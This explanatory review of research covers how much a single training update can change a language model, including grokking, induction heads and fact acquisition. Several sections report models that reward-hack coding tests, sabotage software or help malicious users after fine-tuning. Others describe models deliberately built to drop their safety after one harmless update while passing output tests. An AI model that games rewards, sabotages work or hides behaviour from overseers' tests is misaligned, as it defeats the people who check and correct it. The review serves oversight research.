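*LoRA Without Regret* notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. A method that also trained the model to predict its observations could learn far more from each episode.

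### What the bit limit leaves out

The limit covers information about the reward, but the update also depends on the response itself. Suppose a model happens to write a random 40-digit string and receives a reward. The update makes that exact string more likely, although the reward provided only approval and the digits came from the model's own random sampling. An update can therefore write something complicated into the weights even when the bit count is low. Training could not have steered the model to a particular string the developers had in mind, however, because the chance of sampling it is one in 10⁴⁰.

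*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, tries to explain why reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten updates despite providing so little information. It argues that nearly all of this information concerns success at the task, whereas most of the information in ordinary text does not. It concludes that reinforcement learning works only when pretraining has brought the model close to the desired behaviour.

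As evidence, the essay cites the observation that models improve less when they simply imitate their own successful answers, which it attributes to noise from tokens unrelated to success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) complicates that explanation. For a pass-or-fail reward, averaged over all possible responses, the first policy gradient update points in the same direction as the first update that imitates the model's successes. The two differ only in length, by a factor of 1 divided by the success rate. Irrelevant tokens therefore cannot change the average direction of the first update. Any advantage of reinforcement learning must come from how it handles a limited sample or from later updates.

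Storing information in the weights also differs from building structure that uses it. In the parity problem, fewer than 18 bits are enough to identify the three relevant inputs among 100, and that information would fit into one update. But by the formula of Abbe and colleagues, greedy training needs about 10,000 updates to learn to compute the parity.

A chess program that trains only against itself is a more extreme case. The rules and the results of its games describe very compactly what it has to learn, but long training can turn them into a large and complicated network. An overseer can't infer how much structure training will build from the number of bits in the training data.

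### When unrelated data carries a trait

Information about one model can also reach another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who named this effect subliminal learning. In the experiment, a teacher model prompted to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too.

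Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler case, in which a teacher and a student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss, such as the loss on sentences about owls. The student then takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. Unless the two steps are perpendicular, the student's loss on the owl sentences falls too.

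The first-order estimate shows why. Let d be the teacher's weight change, and suppose the student learns from squared error on a single output. The student's weight change, s, satisfies

s·d ≈ student's learning rate × (teacher's change in that output)².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The teacher moved in the direction that lowers the owl loss, so any positive overlap with that direction lowers the student's owl loss too. This holds whatever the inputs are about.

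The formula also shows that the effect can be tiny. Suppose a network's preference for owls equals w₁, and its output on a number task is 0.1·w₁ + w₂. The teacher raises w₁ by 0.1, which raises its number output by 0.01. With a learning rate of 1, one gradient step toward the teacher's number output raises the student's w₁ by 0.001 and its w₂ by 0.01. The student's preference for owls rises only 1% as much as the teacher's.

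The shared starting point matters because it gives each weight the same role in both networks. If a student's number output were −0.1·w₁ + w₂ instead, raising that output by 0.01 would lower w₁ by 0.001. This would slightly weaken the student's preference for owls, even though it learned from the same data.

The theorem covers students that match the teacher's full output probabilities, but not training on sampled or filtered text. It also doesn't guarantee anything about many updates in a row. It doesn't cover the cat experiment either, because the teacher's trait there comes from a prompt rather than a gradient step. The theorem helps explain transfer, but it can't be used to work out how strong the effect will be. It also can't settle whether the effect in language models depends on LoRA, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* claims.

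The theorem gives overseers a reason not to judge an update only by reading its batch. A list of numbers can contain nothing about owls and still move the weights in the owl direction if a closely related model generated it.

### Writing and selecting

All of these limits apply to writing new content, and an update that selects among existing behaviours can avoid them almost entirely. Finn and Levine (2017) proved an extreme case in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, a study of meta-learning, in which developers train a network so that it will learn new tasks well later. They showed that a single update of ordinary gradient descent is enough for a sufficiently deep network with suitable starting weights to approximate any learning algorithm, meaning any procedure that takes a set of training examples and a new input and returns an answer.

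For example, suppose a network has ten selector weights, all starting at 0. The first update pushes each one slightly up or down, depending on the batch. The rest of the network amplifies the signs and uses them as a ten-bit code to activate one of 1,024 built-in behaviours. The update has written only ten bits, but the selected behaviour can be as complicated as the network has room for. With 20 selector weights, an update could choose among more than a million behaviours.

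The complexity is in the starting weights, and some earlier process has to put it there. Meta-learning does this by optimizing the starting weights for how well the network performs after an update. The ordinary update rule doesn't include this objective. Finn and Levine prove only that suitable weights exist, not that ordinary training is likely to find them.

Ordinary training can still produce a milder version for other reasons. A model that predicts varied text learns many styles and skills, and cues for choosing between them. A reward carrying very few bits of information can then strengthen one of these behaviours. This is how the essay on reinforcement learning explains reinforcement learning's rapid gains.

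An overseer can look for structure that an update selects in the copy of the model saved just before the update, where it must already exist, whereas content that the update writes may have no earlier form to find. However, the overseer would have to recognise the selected structure while it was still inactive, when tests of the model's outputs might not reveal it.

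## Experiments that give a language model one or a few updates

In theory, a single update can have almost no effect, or it can switch on any behaviour the network already contains. To find out what happens in real language models, researchers apply one or a few updates and compare the model before and after.

### One exposure to a new fact

New facts are a good test of how much an update can add to a model, because the model can only have learned them from the batch. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used OLMo, a family of language models whose developers publish Adam's running averages and the training data in its original order. The researchers could therefore resume pretraining from a checkpoint almost exactly as the developers had run it, except that they added some passages.

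GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each passage filled part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048 sequences, which held about 4 million tokens in total. Forty of the passages appeared in training once. Another 40 appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, and each of the remaining 40 appeared in ten differently worded versions.

After every update, Chang and colleagues measured the log-probability the model gave to the last few words of 15 test sentences per passage. Five came straight from the passage, five paraphrased it, and five required the model to combine several of its statements.

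Even one exposure produced a clear rise, which was largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. The rise took several updates to peak because Adam uses a running average of gradients. Chang and colleagues looked for the peak within 50 updates, by which time the passage's gradient has about 0.5% of its initial weight in that average.

The gain then faded, quickly at first and more slowly later. Chang and colleagues measured the rate on passages the model had seen ten times, so the gain from a single exposure may fade differently. For copied sentences, the 7-billion-weight model lost about 25 percentage points of its peak gain each time the number of updates since the peak grew tenfold. On the fitted line, about a third of the gain remains after 1,000 updates, the usual gap between Pythia checkpoints. The line reaches zero after about 25,000 updates, an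 extrapolation far beyond the end of the experiment.

With batches of only 128 sequences, each passage made up a larger share of the batch, and repeated passages produced larger gains that faded faster. Passages shown once produced only small gains, which Chang and colleagues attribute to restarting training without Adam's running averages. The same batch can therefore have quite different effects depending on the optimizer's state.

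A later checkpoint of the same model learned no more from one exposure than an earlier checkpoint did, but the 7-billion-weight model learned more than the 1-billion-weight model. Both models are small by present standards, so current models may learn more from one exposure.

These results mostly support the view that training adds new content in small amounts. Chang and colleagues suggest that a fact appears in a model's answers only after many small gains have added up, and that a fact the model sees too rarely fades between exposures and never appears. But they measured probabilities, not the model's generated answers. If they are right, an overseer who reads only the answers will see no sign of the fact while the gains accumulate, and it will then seem to appear suddenly.

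### How a new text changes unrelated answers

Training on a text can also change a model's answers to questions that have nothing to do with it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using 1,320 short texts, most of them strange. Each text contains one of 12 keywords that name colours, places, jobs or foods. One text says that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model began to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

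Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. They measure it by how many times more probable the keyword becomes, on average, in unrelated sentences on the same theme. If the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio for that sentence would be 100. The effect was much weaker on other themes, such as countries or jobs.

The probability that the model gave to the keyword at its place in the text, measured before training, predicted priming. Priming usually followed when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little when it was higher. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families.

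In Sun and colleagues' main experiments, the text appeared in 20 to 40 consecutive batches, so the results describe a few dozen updates. They also put the text in only one of every 20 batches, with ordinary training data in between. The pattern was already clear after three exposures, which took about 40 updates. Each batch held eight examples, so the text made up an eighth of it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a passage filled at most one sequence in 2,048. A text can therefore have far more influence during fine-tuning with small batches than during pretraining.

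The first-order estimate does not explain the threshold by itself. The error on a keyword is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.99 for a probability of 1 in 100 and 0.9999 for 1 in 10,000, so the first update pushes both keywords up by almost the same amount. Sun and colleagues considered whether surprising texts cause more priming because memorising them requires a larger change in the model's probabilities. In PaLM 2, priming grew with memorisation over the first five updates. Gemma and Llama did not show this link, and the mechanism is still unknown.

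Sun and colleagues also tested which weight changes mattered by adding up each weight's change over 20 updates and cancelling the largest 8%. PaLM 2 retained its memory of the text, but priming fell by a median of 96%. When they kept only the largest 15%, both the memory and the priming remained, so the memory did not depend on any one group of weights. An overseer who examined only the largest changes would mostly see the source of the priming, and removing those changes would leave the new content in place.

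### One example can mean thousands of updates

Training on a single example is very different from making a single update, because the example can be used many times. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model with 1.5 billion weights was trained repeatedly on one mathematics problem, which was to find the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, about as high as with 1,209 training problems.

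At each step of this training, the model made 1,024 attempts at the sail problem, and the developers computed eight updates from them. The best score came at step 1,860, after about 14,900 updates. With a different problem, the best score, 64.0%, came at step 20, which is still 160 updates.

The model also had much of the ability before training. It could usually solve all of the sail problem except the final cube root, for which its answers varied. Wang and colleagues found that for some training problems, much of the improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format, although the sail problem brought clear gains beyond that. When they removed the reward and trained only for more varied output, the score still rose to 63.4%, so most of the gain did not require information about which answers were correct.

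*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach to other subjects. Training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem that combined several subjects worked even better. One problem seems unlikely to have taught the model all of this from scratch. Both papers are better evidence that training can activate existing abilities with very little data than that one update is enough.

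A commenter on an AI safety forum observed that one large step often fails where several small steps on the same batch succeed. The commenter cited experiments in which fine-tuning a model on only one or two examples, but over several updates, recovered an ability the model had been hiding.

The toy network from the beginning, with a single weight of 2 and a loss of (w − 5)², behaves this way. Ten updates with a learning rate of 0.1 reduce the loss from 9 to about 0.1. One update with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight from 2 to 8, which is just as far from the best value of 5, so the loss stays at 9. Smaller steps work better because training recomputes the slope after each one.

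The commenter also ran a quick, informal experiment, training a small language model repeatedly on the same batch and comparing the directions in which the weights moved. The directions were similar, but less so than the commenter had expected. This suggests that the direction of movement changes even when the data stay the same, so one update of any size may be unable to produce a result that takes ten small updates.

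### Two theorems about hidden fragility

These experiments all started from ordinary models, but *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) considers models that someone has deliberately built to misbehave after one harmless update. Its theory starts with a list of forbidden pairs, each an input and an answer the model must not give, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that provides them. A model is statically aligned if it gives none of the forbidden answers. It is robust to a batch if it still gives none after one gradient step on that batch, with any step size.

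The first theorem implies that a network can pass every possible output test and still behave badly after one update. Under some technical conditions, for any list of forbidden pairs and any batch, two networks can have identical outputs on every input even though only one is robust. The proof generalises the earlier example of the two-weight network with weights (1, 1) or (10, 0.1).

The technical conditions exclude a few special cases, such as a network that makes no error on the batch, because its gradient is zero and the update changes nothing. The formal proof uses squared error and updates only the last two layers, but Bakman and colleagues say the construction extends to other common losses. The batch can be entirely harmless and unrelated in subject to the forbidden answers.

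The second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a network can hide in this way has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of hidden parameters. In the formal version, the hidden layer needs only slightly more units than there are answers, so a layer of 1,000 units could hide nearly 1,000 answers, again under technical conditions.

Like Finn and Levine's theorem, these results show only that suitable weights exist. They also apply only to tests of outputs. An overseer with access to the weights could apply the update to a copy and test the result.

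### One harmless update on real models

Bakman and colleagues then built fragile versions of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They compared each with its original before and after one update on 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and responses. The step size was 0.0001. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Test | Original, before | Original, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
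|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (safe answers) | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.085 |
| HarmfulQA (safe answers) | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.427 |
| TriviaQA (correct answers) | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.549 | 0.062 |
| Private facts (revealed) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

AdvBench and HarmfulQA consist of harmful requests, and another model judged whether each answer was safe. TriviaQA measures honesty here because the fragile model was meant to start giving false answers. The private facts are about fictitious authors, and the model is supposed to withhold them.

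Before the update, the fragile model looked much like the original. Afterwards, it gave unsafe answers to more than nine in ten AdvBench requests. Its AdvBench score fell by 0.869, more than 400 times the change in the original, although the original's change was only about one answer in 500. Fragile Mistral's AdvBench score fell similarly, from 0.948 to 0.044.

The capability-continuity argument assumes that a model will misbehave clumsily before it misbehaves well. Here, training takes the score straight from 0.954 to 0.085, so an overseer has no version with an intermediate score to test.

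The new behaviour was obvious, however. In one published example, the fragile model answered a request for a fact with a true statement about a war between Britain and Zanzibar. After the update, it claimed that the Earth was a giant purple planet. A model that skilfully misled people to protect its goals would behave very differently, and any developer who retested the model after the update would notice the change at once.

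### Limits of the effect

The misbehaviour depended on which examples were in the batch. With 32 different Alpaca examples, fragile Llama's AdvBench score fell to 0.094. With examples from Dolly, another collection of instructions, it fell to 0.223, but the TriviaQA score hardly changed. With mathematics problems from GSM8K, the AdvBench score was still 0.923, the TriviaQA score stayed at 0.549, and the model revealed none of the private facts.

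The first-order estimate probably explains this, because the gradients from Alpaca and Dolly instructions are probably more similar to each other than to those from mathematics problems. A developer who checked a model by applying one harmless update to a copy could therefore choose the wrong batch and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. The GSM8K result also covers only one update, so it does not rule out misbehaviour after several.

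The effect also disappeared at the smallest step size. Bakman and colleagues built separate fragile models for steps of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and the first two sizes worked. At 0.00001, fragile Llama's AdvBench score was 0.54 before the update and 0.53 after it, so the model failed the original test and the update changed its score little.

This fits the earlier steepness inequality, since the model must respond more sharply to produce the same change with a tenth of the step size. The first theorem applies at any fixed step size, so fragile networks exist even for very small steps, but they may be much harder to build in practice. Bakman and colleagues found that one method failed at one setting, which is weaker evidence than a proof that no such model exists.

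Someone might also catch a fragile language model with enough ordinary tests. The fragile models score slightly differently from the originals, so their outputs are not identical, unlike those of the networks in the theorem. Bakman and colleagues accept this, but argue that a builder could make a model pass any fixed set of tests known in advance. If so, developers have a reason to keep some tests secret, though even secret tests would not detect a network whose outputs were identical to the original's.

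### Hidden strings and adapter rank

Bakman and colleagues measured how much a model could hide by building versions of Llama that produced certain random strings only after an update, again on 32 Alpaca examples. Each string was ten tokens long and came in response to a random 16-token input. A string counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 afterwards.

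One experiment varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, the matrix that LoRA trains. As the rank rose from 2 to 16, the largest number of strings that a model could hide grew almost in proportion. This agrees with the second theorem, but it is only indirect evidence for Bakman and colleagues' claim that larger models can hide more, because the experiment varied the number of trainable weights within one model and did not compare models of different sizes.

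If each token is chosen at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000, a ten-token string contains about 170 bits of information. The Alpaca examples contain none of that information, so the update could not have written the strings into the weights. The strings must have already been there in some form, and the update only activated them.

The experiment gives only limited evidence about how much hidden structure one update can build, because the structure took many earlier updates to put in place. During those updates, an overseer would have had many chances to notice it by watching the model's internals, but far fewer by watching only the outputs, which the builders deliberately kept normal.

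### Evidence from the unaltered models

The original models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* serve as a control because nobody had prepared them to fail. Bakman and colleagues gave the original Llama one update on each of the four batches separately, with a step size of 0.0001. No safety or honesty score moved by more than 0.013, and the model revealed no private facts. These results are direct evidence for the small-step view in ordinary models.

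The original Mistral was less stable than the original Llama. After one update on mathematics problems, its AdvBench score fell from 0.852 to 0.786, which is about 33 more unsafe answers per 500 requests. That drop seems too large to be chance, although it is much smaller than the fragile version's collapse. With a step size of 0.001, the original Mistral broke down completely, while the original Llama's safety and honesty scores barely changed.

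The control is also narrower than it may seem. The paper defines an update as a plain gradient step, whose length is the step size times the length of the gradient. If Adam moved each of 3 billion weights by the full learning rate, the total distance would be about 55,000 times the learning rate. A plain step at the same rate would go that far only if the gradient had a length of about 55,000, so an Adam update could well have a larger effect. The tests also measured only answers, so stable scores cannot rule out changes inside the model.

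Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces models as fragile as theirs. In an online discussion of the work, one of them guessed that harmless training was unlikely to do so. They consider milder forms of fragility more plausible, such as a model that misbehaves after many harmless updates or a few harmful ones. In support, they cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, including one in which overfitting on ten harmless examples was enough.

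There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would favour extreme fragility, because a hidden response to the next update does not lower the current loss. If such a response arose by accident partway through training, a later update on similar data would probably trigger it, and the misbehaviour would show in the outputs. The danger is greater when someone else fine-tunes a finished model after its developers have tested it.

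Harmful data may have a larger immediate effect than harmless data. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) describes fine-tuning models on dangerous medical advice, which can make a model misbehave on other subjects too. Arnold and Lörch remark that when training adjusts all the weights, the largest change seems to happen within the first update, and later changes are much smaller. This would be important if it held generally, but they mention it only in passing, to explain why they chose a different set-up.

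It is also unclear from the remark how much of the change was harmful. The first update could change a model's tone or the length of its answers more than its willingness to give dangerous advice. Adam's large first update may also contribute to the change if training has no warm-up. In Arnold and Lörch's main experiment, which trained only a rank-1 addition to a single matrix, the outputs changed fastest more than 80 updates into the 397-update run.

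## How suddenly behaviour and internal structure change during whole training runs

Experiments with one or a few updates test only the updates that researchers choose to make. If one update in 100,000 has a large effect, such experiments will probably miss it. Records of whole training runs cover every update. Some show changes that look sudden when the whole run is plotted, but such changes can take thousands of updates. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, cite a finding that the game-playing program AlphaZero "quickly" learned many human chess concepts between updates 10,000 and 30,000.

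We can learn about single updates from such a record only if we know how many updates the change took and how many passed between consecutive samples.

### Induction heads

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about the previous token into each position. The induction head uses this information to attend to an earlier position that followed the same token as the current one, and makes the token at that position more likely to come next. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a story, the model gives "Dursley" a higher probability when it reaches "Mrs" again.

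*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how this mechanism develops in 34 models. It measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. Ordinary one-layer models showed neither change, because they have no second layer to complete the mechanism.

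Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single head could do what had required two. With this change, one-layer models also went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning is only correlational.

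In the small models, the transition took about 2,000 updates. Olsson and colleagues saved a copy every 50 updates, so roughly 40 copies fall within the transition. The learning rate was still warming up for part of that time, so the earliest updates in the transition were smaller than later ones. In most of the larger models, the transition took about 2,400 updates, but the developers had saved copies only when the number of updates doubled, so only one copy, saved after update 4,096, falls within it.

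Later work has made the timing easier to predict in simplified settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that training of a modified transformer on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In the paper's experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time until it appeared grew with the square of the text's length.

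A network can also start with a cruder mechanism that does not develop into the final one. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer in which first-layer heads helped to reduce the loss early in training by acting directly on the output. By the end of training, removing this direct contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because induction heads in the second layer had taken over. An overseer who expected the early mechanism to develop into the final one would have been watching the wrong part of the network.

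### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement in a network's performance on examples it has not seen, long after it has memorised its training examples. The standard example is a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible sums. They then worked out how the trained network computes its answers.

The network treats each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 hours. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles. The network does this on five clocks that run at different speeds, or frequencies. For a sum a + b and a candidate answer c, each clock contributes a score proportional to

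cos(w × (a + b − c)),

where w is the clock's frequency. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, so the five clocks agree on the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

Nanda and colleagues used this explanation to build two measures of progress. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only the five frequencies in the network's outputs, and the excluded loss by removing those frequencies and testing the network on the training examples. Removing the frequencies barely raises the loss of a network that has memorised its answers, but raises it a lot for one that computes them.

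Every update used all the training examples. The network memorised them within about 1,400 updates. From then until about update 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose, which showed that the network was relying more and more on arithmetic. The test loss fell only between updates 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every update, removed the memorised answers.

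So the arithmetic circuit formed over 8,000 updates without any visible effect on the test loss. The final improvement came largely from removing memorisation. Suppose that on an unseen sum, the circuit adds 5 to the score of the right answer, but memorisation adds 8 to the score of a wrong one, so the network answers incorrectly. If weight decay then reduces the 8 to 2, the network answers correctly, although the circuit hasn't changed. An update can therefore reveal hidden structure just by weakening whatever was masking it.

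The change also shows in much simpler statistics. ICLR Blogposts describes a similar run of 500 passes through the data, in which a hidden Markov model (a statistical method for dividing a sequence into stages) received only summary statistics of the weights, such as their averages and variances, and no loss values. It divided the run into three stages that roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence.

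### Features during pretraining

Researchers can work out by hand the single mechanism a network uses for modular addition, but a language model contains too many mechanisms for that, so they look for features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text, such as a plural noun. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of features and reconstructs each activation from a few of them.

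Tracking features over training is difficult if each checkpoint gets its own dictionary. Dictionaries trained from different random starts learn partly different features, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out, so matching them between checkpoints is error-prone. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. It reconstructs the activation at checkpoint t as

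f₁·d₁(t) + f₂·d₂(t) + f₃·d₃(t) + … + a constant for that checkpoint.

The number f₁ measures how strongly the first feature responds to a piece of text, and is the same for every checkpoint. The vector d₁(t) is the feature's direction at checkpoint t. A penalty in the crosscoder's training pushes this vector towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent. The length of d₁(t) therefore measures how far the feature has developed.

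*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features were present in the random starting network, dipped and recovered around update 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around update 1,000. Most features also turned sharply at that point, to directions almost perpendicular to their old ones.

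Before update 1,000, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. This alone accounted for most of the early fall in loss. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical stage and a feature-learning stage. More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was moderate (about 0.31).

Ge and colleagues also found that removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted every ability they tested. One was making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not with "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" appeared later.

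Some features formed gradually and others abruptly. But "abruptly" is imprecise here, because Ge and colleagues used 32 of the 154 checkpoints. The samples on either side of update 1,000 are at updates 512 and 2,000, and late in training, neighbouring samples are nearly 14,000 updates apart. Ge and colleagues list this coarse sampling as a limitation, since a crosscoder needs more compute as the number of checkpoints grows.

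When a change appears to happen also depends on what researchers measure. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form within the first 5 billion tokens in most of their models. In the larger Pythia model, features associated with induction mostly appeared between updates 10,000 and 100,000, or roughly 21 to 210 billion tokens. The models and data differ, but much of the gap more likely arises because a head can start copying simple patterns long before the model develops specialised features that depend on them.

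Internal change can continue after test scores have levelled off. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares Pythia checkpoints after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Some features that first detected particular tokens came to detect a whole grammatical category, such as nouns formed from verbs, even after accuracy had stopped improving. The last two checkpoints are about 134,000 updates apart, which is too far to date the change closely.

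*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also found clear thresholds in training time at which features for particular subjects emerge. *Learning to Read Out* applies a crosscoder to the weights of the output layer instead of activations, to track how a feature comes to influence the model's choice of tokens. This helps in studying hidden structure, because a feature can exist for some time before the output layer makes much use of it.

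### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning runs are short, so they give a much closer view of individual updates, and they can produce changes that matter directly for safety. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Some of the models then praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes its cause as still contested.

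Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which adds a single outer product baᵀ to one weight matrix. The adapter can push the activations only along the direction b, which is easy to track. During training, b rotated sharply over a small part of the run, and Turner and colleagues reported a matching transition in behaviour.

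Arnold and Lörch found a less exact match, with the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the batch pushes on the weights, peaking before the main change in behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) summarises their results as showing that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour they measured, and that it deteriorated after changes in style and persona had peaked. The timing of a sharp rotation inside an adapter therefore doesn't reliably show when a model becomes dangerous.

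To follow the change in 12 openly available models, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment somewhat, they counted a model as misaligned only if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the other. Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds.

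Each run lasted about 40 updates. The last checkpoint without significant misalignment came between updates 8 and 36, and by then the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure coding skill. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, this checkpoint was at update 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was at update 24 with one seed and update 12 with the other, so the same model trained on the same data can change at quite different times.

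DeepSeek-V3.1 gained at least 93% of the measured skill in eight fine-tuning updates, or about 12% per update on average. Estimates of how much a single update can do are rare. Much of the skill was probably present before fine-tuning, since large code datasets contain many insecure programs, but one update can still account for a substantial share of a change in behaviour.

The onset of misalignment is harder to interpret because it depends on a significance test. Suppose the gap between the two copies grows by 0.05 points at every update, and the test can detect only gaps of at least 0.4. The test will first detect misalignment at update 8, although that update widened the gap no more than each of the previous seven did. But in the published curve for one DeepSeek run, the gap stayed near zero until update 8 and then widened sharply, so steady drift doesn't explain that case.

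Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the effect in the very first update, using a language model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf collected pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same questions and defined a margin:

margin = average log-probability of the misaligned answers − average log-probability of the aligned answers.

The first-order estimate then gives the effect of the first Adam update on the margin. Averaged over 75 groups of questions, the estimated shift towards the misaligned answers was larger for insecure code than for identical code presented as educational. The difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both, and it had the expected sign in 69% of the groups.

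The estimate also predicted the questions on which the margin would move most over the next 375 updates, with a correlation of about 0.8. Most of this correlation arose because the margin moves more easily on some questions than on others, whatever the training data. The model's actual answers did not show the expected difference. After training, the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational copies.

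### What the fine-tuning activates

Nadaf also tested whether the broad misalignment draws on something already in the model. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations revealed a small set of directions that were largely shared across four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine.

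Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. These results are good evidence that the fine-tuning at least partly activates existing structure. But they come from a single model, and the blocking also stopped the model from learning the intended narrow behaviour.

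*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. It found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how badly its answers to those questions would score afterwards. The prediction worked even with activations from the version of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

### Reward hacking at Anthropic

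Reinforcement learning can cause a similar change. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from the company's production training. They first told the model about possible hacks, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt.

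When the model learned to hack, it also scored higher on tests of wider misalignment. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage software. If the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment did not appear. As with the educational code, the wider misalignment depended more on what the behaviour appeared to mean than on the behaviour itself.

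Two curves that rise together do not show whether the change took one update or hundreds. The width of the window in updates is also hard to compare across studies, because one reinforcement learning step may contain several updates. In the experiment with the sail problem, each step contained eight.

Reinforcement learning can produce a steep curve without any unusual update. Suppose a model hacks with probability p, and hacking earns 1 point while honest attempts earn 0. The average push towards hacking is then proportional to p × (1 − p), which is about 25 times as large when the model hacks half the time as when it hacks 1% of the time. The hacking rate therefore stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly, although every update follows the same rule. Because the model had already learned about the hacks, the reward only had to make them more frequent.

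### Jumps and metrics

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a model. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues this about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. If a test gives credit only when every token of an answer is correct, the score can rise steeply while the accuracy on each token improves steadily, as in the earlier example of the 100-step task. Many of the jumps disappeared when the researchers used measures that give partial credit.

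Their argument compares models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints of one model. This is a good reason to distrust a jump in exact-match accuracy or in the share of answers that fall below a cut-off. Nadaf's misalignment rates have this weakness, because the model that judged the answers used only about ten different scores and the cut-off was a single number. The margin does not have this problem. Schreiber and Goldstein checked their results with average scores as well as proportions, and both classified the same models as misaligned.

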